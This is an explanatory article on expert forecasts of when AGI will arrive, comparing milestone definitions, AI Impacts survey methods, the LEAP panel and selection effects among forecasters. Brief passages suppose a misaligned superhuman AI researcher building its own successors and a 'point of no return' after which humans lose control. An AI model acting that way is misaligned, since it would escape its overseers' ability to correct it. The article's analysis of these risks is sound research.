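# Expert forecasts of near-term AGI and the cyber, biological and disinformation risks tied to them

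## What a forecast of AGI within a few years claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. As of late 2026, researchers, companies and professional forecasters give arrival dates more than two decades apart. In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, gives 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

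These dates are for different events. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone covers only AI research at AI companies. Lifland and colleagues place it roughly at the point where an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. LEAP's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law and accountancy, and has to be on sale. A SAR could therefore arrive in 2027 and LEAP's AGI in 2050.

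Differences in terminology explain only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also forecast what they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. TED-AI requires at least as much skill as LEAP's AGI, yet LEAP's median expert gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Timing may explain some of this difference, since the LEAP panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast in the autumn. They did so mainly because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. The rest of the difference reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

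### The main definitions

Two more definitions come from a series of surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and others about "full automation of labour" (FAOL). Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, runs two AGI questions, one for a weaker system and one for a stronger one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, discusses both.

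| Milestone | Source | What has to be true | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | All tasks; feasibility only |
| FAOL | Grace and colleagues | For any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people | All occupations; feasibility only |
| LEAP's AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | A system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional (at the 2025 standard) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour | Non-physical work; commercially available |
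| Metaculus, weak and strong AGI | Sarma and colleagues | A system meets concrete criteria that the site fixed in advance | Some criteria include robotics |
| SAR | Lifland and colleagues | An AI company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI | AI research only; may stay inside the company |

A stricter definition often does not produce a later date, although one would expect it to. HLMI is stricter than LEAP's AGI because it covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's AGI excludes physical work and may cost five times as much as a person. The newest round of the researcher survey nevertheless gave a median of 2042 for HLMI, eight years before LEAP's median, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. The surveys differ in their respondents, dates and question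 format, and any of these can move an answer by years.

HLMI and FAOL are a sharper example, because they describe nearly the same state of the world, yet the median for FAOL in that same round was 2098. Both questions carry the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so FAOL does not require employers to have actually replaced their workers. Sarma and colleagues describe it as if it does, in a review that language models largely drafted and human researchers then checked. Some respondents may also have read adoption into the question, which might help explain the gap. HLMI also has an older and much easier meaning, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the RAND review uses both meanings.

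Under looser definitions, some researchers say AGI already exists. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers online in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of those polled, 22.3% answered that such a system already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). A poll this small is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but these respondents don't necessarily disagree with a LEAP expert who expects AGI in 2050 under a stricter definition.

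Readers make the opposite mistake with narrow milestones, which they take for AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast a date for a programming milestone called "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, tracks a similar milestone, "Superhuman Coder", and openly uses it as a proxy for AGI. The proxy is reasonable only if AI that can program this well will soon automate AI research, and automated research will soon produce the other abilities AGI requires. This process, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does further research, is called recursive self-improvement. Someone who doubts it can accept the coding date and still expect AGI decades later.

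### Capability, deployment and social effect

Even forecasters who define AGI the same way may be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability existence comes when a system with the ability first exists anywhere, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment comes when people have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working. The onset of societal transformation comes when the ability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

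Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects. RAND gives the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both may be right. Forecasts of HLMI, FAOL and SAR are all about capability. LEAP's definition goes a little further by requiring the system to be commercially available within a price limit, but nobody has to have bought it.

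The length of time between the stages is disputed. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the ChatGPT figure measures only deployment, whereas the factory figure covers the reorganisation of work that followed deployment. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might shorten the intervals by helping with its own introduction, which would make past technologies a poor guide.

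Some forecasters date other events. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists several in a November 2026 post: when AI has taken over AI research, when there is some effect in the physical world, and when we reach a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return could come well before any visible social change. Forecasting it also requires a theory of how people would lose control, unlike forecasting test scores.

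### Reading a probability distribution over dates

A careful forecaster assigns probabilities to many years rather than naming one, but the public hears only a single number drawn from that distribution. The table gives a hypothetical forecast, made in late 2026, for a defined milestone.

| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
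|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 14% | 24% |
| 2029 | 12% | 36% |
| 2030 | 9% | 45% |
| 2031 | 7% | 52% |
| 2032–2035 | 16% | 68% |
| 2036–2050 | 17% | 85% |
| After 2050, or never | 15% | – |

This forecaster's most likely single year (the mode) is 2028, but she gives a 76% chance that the milestone will not have been reached by the end of that year. Her median is 2031, the first year by whose end she thinks the milestone is more likely than not to have been reached. Her 10% year is 2027. A journalist could accurately report any of these three years as her forecast. The median is later than the mode because the distribution has a long tail of later dates, since the milestone cannot arrive in the past and there is no limit on how late it could be.

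*AI 2027* shows how easily readers confuse these numbers. In this scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. One of the co-authors had explained this at publication in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but they kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the co-author suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

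A story written step by step is also biased towards early dates. A commenter in the forum thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* pointed out that an author who keeps choosing the most likely next step will underestimate the most likely total time. Suppose a path has two steps, and each has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. The author would give each step its most likely length, one year, so the story would last two years. But the chance of the two steps taking two years in total is only 16%, while the most likely total, four years, has a 33% chance.

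A conditional forecast holds only if some stated condition is met, and dropping the condition changes the date. In the invented table, the chance of arrival by 2050 is 85%. Among the futures in which the milestone does arrive by then, half the probability (42.5 points out of 85) has accumulated during 2030, so the conditional median is 2030, a year earlier than the plain one. LEAP's 2050 is a median of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute reports an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, a 50% chance that this happens by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying gives about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The panel's unconditional median would then fall somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because the median of one answer times the median of another is not exactly any expert's view.)

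The SAR forecast is conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, which makes its date earlier in the same way. If the invented table had the same condition, its 52% chance of arrival by the end of 2031 would apply only without a slowdown. If its author also saw a 30% chance of a slowdown that would push the milestone past 2031, her overall chance would be about 36%.

A single median date for a group's forecast hides both how uncertain each person is and how much people disagree. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 researcher survey, pooling the questions about tasks and occupations, and recommends giving two dates. The median expert thought full automation was 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. About a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 at 1% or less.

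### The argument for urgency

People who cite an early date usually want action. They argue that a certain capability will exist by that date, that it could lead to serious harm, and that too little time remains to prepare. Lifland and colleagues make all three claims. They expect a SAR in 2027. They believe companies are not on track to align one, or make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that using a misaligned SAR to build its own successors would put people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training method. They conclude that it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development.

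The argument holds only if all three claims are true. Someone who gives the date a 50% chance, harm a 40% chance if the date is right, and inadequate preparation a 50% chance if both are true should give all three together a 10% chance. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. A better model of AI progress can make the date more precise without showing whether a system that does excellent AI research would help a novice in a biology laboratory, or whether a persuasive text changes how anyone votes.

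Sarma and colleagues stress that systems well short of general intelligence might still pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. These dangers could therefore be near even if sceptics are right that AGI is further off. Evidence that today's systems have a dangerous ability is also not evidence that AGI is near.

The terms "uplift" and "capability threshold" help connect an AI system's abilities to its dangers. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with existing tools such as web search. If 20 of 100 novices complete a task with web search and 30 of a comparable 100 complete it with web search and an AI system, the uplift is ten percentage points. Without the comparison group, a system that only repeats what a search engine finds could look dangerous even if it adds nothing. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability,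 defined in a developer's safety policy, that requires the developer to apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all adopted such policies. The triggers are specific dangerous abilities, so they don't depend on one's views about the arrival of AGI.

Whether there is enough time to prepare depends on how fast AI progresses and how long the preparation takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next advance easier, decades of progress could happen in years, creating "extreme planning challenges" for policymakers. The report also cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters,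 who are generalists with a record of unusual accuracy.

Some policies need more preparation time than others. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to the first appearance of a capability, because a dangerous capability can matter before anyone deploys it widely. They would let policies on jobs and education follow economic changes as they become visible. They also cite 2024 war games in which participants' recommendations varied greatly with their definition of AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

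The chance that AGI arrives early can matter more for preparation than the median forecast. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, and the RAND review recommends treating early AGI the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, below the AI Futures Project's estimate. He still considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later.

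## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, with almost identical questions each time. In the first survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. In the latest, that date was 2042. The 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers occupations rather than tasks, has been more than fifty years later than the HLMI date in every survey.

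| Year of survey | HLMI, 50% chance by | FAOL, 50% chance by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio. Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues explain that the date moved by a year after AI Impacts changed its code and improved its data cleaning. The latest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026, so the 2042 date reflects what researchers thought almost two years ago.

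Portfolio points out that the forecast wait for HLMI has shrunk by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years are the time that passed between the surveys. Most of the rest comes from a shift between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The forecast date moved thirteen years earlier in that period, after moving by one year in the previous six.

Forecasts of specific abilities moved much less. AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved earlier by one year on average, though 11 moved later. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later, even though the date for HLMI had moved earlier. This suggests that researchers changed their general impression of AI's prospects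 more than their view of any particular task.

### Who answers

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. It found email addresses for 20,066 people, 92% of the total, but 1,607 of the addresses did not work. It offered payment to one random group of 1,003 people and none to a second group of the same size, compared how many replied, and then offered everyone $50. Of those with a working address, 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question.

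The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered only researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The 2023 survey included more conferences, but this does not explain the thirteen-year shift in forecasts, because the 2023 respondents who had published at those two conferences held much the same views as the full sample.

A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey this size. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, cites an analysis that would predict about 10% for a mailing to more than 20,000 people. A larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 got 4%. The response rate matters less than whether the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts' invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which gave people with strong opinions about AGI little reason to reply more often than others.

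AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not replied. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and women 66% as likely. People who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely, and this group expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date for HLMI.

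Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts or activists are unlikely to have driven the result. This also means that most of the answers are quick guesses by people who know the technology well, made in a survey that takes about 15 minutes.

The 2024 survey followed the same design. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. It then excluded responses from people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580.

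The researchers who ran the AI Impacts survey think their sample probably contains too few people from frontier AI companies, Portfolio reports, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. Researchers at these companies see the newest systems first and may well expect faster progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate how many years earlier the survey's forecast date would be if it included more company staff, but the date would probably move earlier.

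Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that surveys like this may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Both worries could be right, since people who doubt that AI will amount to much are less likely to make a career of it, and the most optimistic researchers may have moved to companies where they no longer publish.

### How the answers become a date

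AI Impacts assigns the HLMI and FAOL questions at random, so most respondents forecast only one of the two milestones. It also assigns each respondent one of two question formats, which they keep throughout the survey. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will take for the milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL.

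Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts includes the raw answers from 2023. The table shows the median answer to each question.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

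The question format alone doubles the median forecast of the time to an even chance of HLMI. When respondents name a year, the median answer is 20 years away, but when they name a probability, the median answer doesn't reach 50% until 40 years out. After the processing described below, the two figures become 17 and 34 years. If AI Impacts had used only one format, its headline date in 2023 would have been about 2040 or about 2057.

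Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. The fixed-years format produced later dates in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Because the mix of formats stays the same, the trend across surveys is more reliable than any of the dates.

To combine the formats, AI Impacts turns each respondent's three answers into a continuous curve that shows the probability of the milestone rising over time. It uses gamma distributions, which start at zero, can have a long tail of late dates, and are defined by two numbers called shape and scale. It chooses the curve that minimizes the squared differences in probability from the three answers. For example, if a respondent gives the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fits well. It reaches 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

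The gamma curves fit other respondents' answers badly, because a curve with two parameters can't match every set of three answers. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three answers exactly. The combined forecast barely changed, so the poor fit matters only for individual forecasts.

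AI Impacts then averages the curves by taking, for each future year, the mean of all respondents' probabilities that the milestone will have arrived. The headline date, often called the median forecast, is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It is the median of the averaged distribution, not the date given by the median researcher.

The difference matters when opinion is lopsided. For the chance of FAOL within 20 years, the median answer was 2% and the mean was 12.3%, because a minority gave high probabilities and pulled the average up. The alternatives have their own problems:

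- Averaging the years doesn't work at all, because there is no upper limit on how late someone can answer. The mean answer for when FAOL will become 50% likely was 784,000 years.
- Some forecasters prefer to average odds rather than probabilities, using the geometric mean, because the plain average hardly notices very low probabilities. If one person says 10% and another 1%, the plain average is 5.5%, and if the second person says 0.1% it is still about 5%. The geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1%. But so many curves in this survey sit at practically 0% or 100% in any given year that the method breaks down.
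- Adamczewski chose the median probability for each year, mostly for convenience, and says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. It gives later dates than the mean for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones.

In the 2023 survey, the average curve for HLMI reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Quoting only 2047 leaves out this span of almost eighty years. The narrow band around the curve in the published graphs shows how precisely AI Impacts has measured the average, though readers can easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. The band gets narrower as more people answer, even if they agree no more than before. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

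Researchers seem only partly aware of how much they disagree with each other. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

### Why occupations come out decades later than tasks

The 2023 respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) 69 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the 2024 respondents put it 56 years after. Yet FAOL should not come later than HLMI. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too.

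This gap already appears in the raw answers, so the processing did not create it. The median answer for the chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. AI Impacts chose the two groups at random, so they are unlikely to have held different opinions beforehand. The cause must lie in the questions. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what it is, though they and others have suggested several possibilities.

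One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People who got the FAOL question were free to allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI. In 2023, the average probability given to HLMI by 2051 was above 50%, while the average for FAOL was 20%. For the instruction to explain that difference, respondents would need to see at least a 60% chance that something disrupts science badly enough to prevent full automation by then. It seems doubtful that most AI researchers think such disruption is that likely.

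The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before they date FAOL, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated, and estimate when that will happen. The most common type of answer was a job in computing or mathematics, which includes their own. Respondents have therefore just considered the hardest case when they reach the FAOL question, and FAOL can't come before the hardest occupation is automatable. People who got the HLMI question had no such reminder. If this explains the gap, the FAOL answers are more carefully considered, and the HLMI date is too early because people forgot about the difficult tasks.

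Respondents may also have thought of physical labour when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", a possibility AI Impacts found plausible when it tested its questions. HLMI includes physical tasks too, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls it "a very high bar". If respondents overlooked the physical tasks, they were forecasting something closer to AGI, and 2042 is a reasonable date for AGI but too early for HLMI as AI Impacts defines it.

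Some respondents may have answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) by estimating when automation would be adopted, not just when it would become possible. Their dates would then include decades of investment, regulation and resistance. If many did this, the FAOL date is too late an estimate of when the capability will arrive, and the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the better one to use.

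The FAOL forecasts deserve more weight if the list of occupations made respondents think harder, but the HLMI forecasts do if respondents misread the FAOL question. AI Impacts could test this by showing the list to a random half of the respondents who get the HLMI question. If that half gave dates several decades later than the other half, the list would be the main cause of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts.

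The 2023 survey contains a third, cruder estimate. Respondents said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would get there in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. But it only weakly supports the earlier date, because human-level performance in one area of AI research is not the same as doing every job, and the pace may change.

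People who cite the survey rarely mention the problem. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. A reader of this literature would learn that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people by 2047, but would probably not learn that their forecast for FAOL is 2116.

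Adamczewski proposes pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, which gives a 50% chance by 2073 for the 2023 survey. This stops people from picking whichever date suits them. But if only some respondents were estimating when machines would do physical work or replace workers, the pooled figure mixes different events, and 2073 is not a good estimate for any of them. He acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter undefined or unstable, rather than say that experts disagree.

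Opinion about full automation of labor (FAOL) is so divided that any single date is misleading. For both 2080 and 2100, one large group of the 2023 respondents considers FAOL almost certain by then, while another considers it almost impossible. The average probability passes 50% not long after 2100, though rather few respondents would themselves have said 50% for that period.

In 2024, surveyed researchers gave 2042 as the date for machines that can do every task and 2098 as the date for every occupation. It is safer to cite both dates and the year of the survey, whether a writer is claiming that researchers expect AGI by 2042 or quoting 2098 to show that it is a long way off.

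### How selection changes the answer

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks (such as human extinction), asked attendees when they expected AGI to arrive. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Forty-eight also gave a date for a 25% chance, and the median was 2030.

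The organisers' definition of AGI resembles FAOL. In both, machines must be able to do jobs better and more cheaply than people, and respondents are told to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The main difference is that the organisers' definition covers more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy rather than all occupations. This could account for many years of the gap between the forecasts, since the last few occupations may be by far the hardest to automate. The attendees also answered 14 months after the latest AI Impacts survey. But these differences do not obviously explain the whole gap between 2098 and 2033.

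The absence of sceptics is more informative than the median. None of the 59 gave a date later than 2045 for a 50% chance. In the 2023 survey, at least 15% of the researchers who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI chose 2073 or later. Many AI researchers hold this view, but almost none of them attend meetings about existential risk.

AI safety researchers would probably expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers do even if working on safety never changed anyone's mind, because the problem looks more urgent to people who expect AGI soon. Imagine 10,000 AI researchers, of whom 2,000 expect AGI within ten years and 8,000 do not. Suppose 5% of the first group go into AI safety, but only 0.5% of the second. The safety field then has 100 people who expect AGI within ten years and 40 who don't. In a poll, 71% of the safety field would expect AGI within ten years, compared with 20% of all the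 researchers. Attendees at a small summit can be selected a second time, if organisers tend to invite people whose work they know and agree with.

The attendees could still be right despite this selection. They have spent far more time on the question than the typical respondent to the AI Impacts survey, and some may have entered the field because they found the evidence convincing. But their agreement is not independent confirmation, because people who disagreed were much less likely to attend. A headline that attributes their predicted dates to "experts" or "AI researchers" in general would be wrong.

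The ordinary researchers polled by Cybernews on 1–9 October 2026 seem to expect AGI sooner than the safety leaders do, which suggests that selection isn't the only factor. The 103 respondents had all published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, and preprints counted. According to Playtech, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Together, 66% thought that AGI existed or would arrive by about 2031. Only 22% of the safety leaders gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

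The definitions probably explain much of this. Cybernews's definition covers only intellectual tasks, so it is far easier to meet than one that requires machines to do 90% of all jobs, including manual ones. Several of the safety leaders said that including physical jobs made their dates later, one of them by one to three years. None of them gave a date before 2027 for a 50% chance, so none thought it more likely than not that AGI in the stricter sense had already arrived. The Cybernews respondents also answered eight months later and chose a period instead of stating a probability. Someone who picks "within two years" may think that is the most likely single period but still expect that AGI will more likely arrive after it.

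In the Cybernews poll, 23 of 103 respondents (22.3%) said AGI exists. Even if the respondents were a random sample of all AI researchers, the true figure could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower. The sample is probably not random, because people with strong feelings about AI have more reason to answer a news outlet's online poll.

In the same poll, 52.4% of respondents said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be. Since 66% said AGI exists or is at most five years away, at least 18% must have given both that answer and the breakthrough answer, which makes the early dates harder to interpret. Some of this group may believe the breakthrough has already happened or is close. Others may have had a more demanding idea of AGI in mind for one question than for the other.

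## Forecasting panels and public forecasting platforms

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly, whereas AI Impacts draws a new sample of researchers for each survey, so a change in its results can come from a change in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in the summer of 2025, surveys the panel about once a month and plans to continue through 2028. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. They picked prominent people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so the panel is not a representative sample of AI researchers. Of the 76 industry members, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

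LEAP members give the surveys more thought than most survey respondents do. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves, about three times as long as the AI Impacts survey takes, and their written explanations averaged 92 words per forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, or 82% of the panel, took part in the second wave. The AI Impacts response rate was 10–15%, but this comparison overstates the difference because the 82% counts only people who had already agreed to join LEAP.

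Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They have less reason than AI specialists to be enthusiastic about AI, so they serve as a check on the experts. It is unclear which of these two groups to trust more when they disagree. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate overall on 38 questions, but *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did.

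In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and the public expected less. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. Murphy and colleagues also found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. This is some evidence against the worry that AI researchers are unusually optimistic because AI is their field.

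A fixed panel can also show which participants changed their minds, while fresh samples would show only how the average changed. In its first and eighth waves, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On the scale it used, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one level.

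### The panel's dates for AGI

In wave 8, which closed on 11 May 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance, but the median superforecaster gave an earlier year, 2047 rather than 2050.

The experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, on the condition that such a vote happens this century. The 20% chance that no such vote happens lowers their chance of AGI by 2039 to 20% (0.8 × 0.25). Their unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is halfway between their figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises evenly over those fifteen years, that happens in 2057 or 2058.

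Multiplying medians is only approximate, and three invented experts show how large the error can be:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, twice the true median of 20%. The error comes from Expert C, who doubts that AGI will come this century but thinks that if it does, it will probably come fairly soon and from something like today's methods. If everyone who thought AGI more likely also expected it earlier, the same person would be the median in every column and the multiplication would be exact. Many LEAP experts probably fit that pattern, so the real error is likely smaller than in this example. The institute could remove the error by multiplying each expert's answers first and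 then taking the median.

The range from 2039 to 2065 also seems to understate the panel's uncertainty, because it shows how unsure a typical expert is but not how much the experts disagree. Across the questions in the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the total variation. On whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%.

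It is also unclear which definition of AGI the experts were using. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post defines AGI by comparison with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote sets a higher bar, "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The main definition is much more detailed and is probably the one panellists saw. If some of them had the footnote's definition in mind, their dates are too late for AGI as the main text defines it.

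Both groups expect AGI late, even though they do not expect slow progress on tests. In the same wave, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030. Both groups therefore expect AGI about two decades after that milestone. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so one profession that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. Forecasters who expect programming skill to lead quickly to skill at everything else, such as the AI Futures Project, disagree with the panel mainly about how long AGI will take after the software milestone.

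The Forecasting Research Institute has since published two more waves, neither of which gives a new date for AGI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers wave 9, which ended on 10 June, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers wave 10, which ended on 7 July. For many of their questions, panellists had to assume either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, which goes beyond LEAP's definition of AGI.

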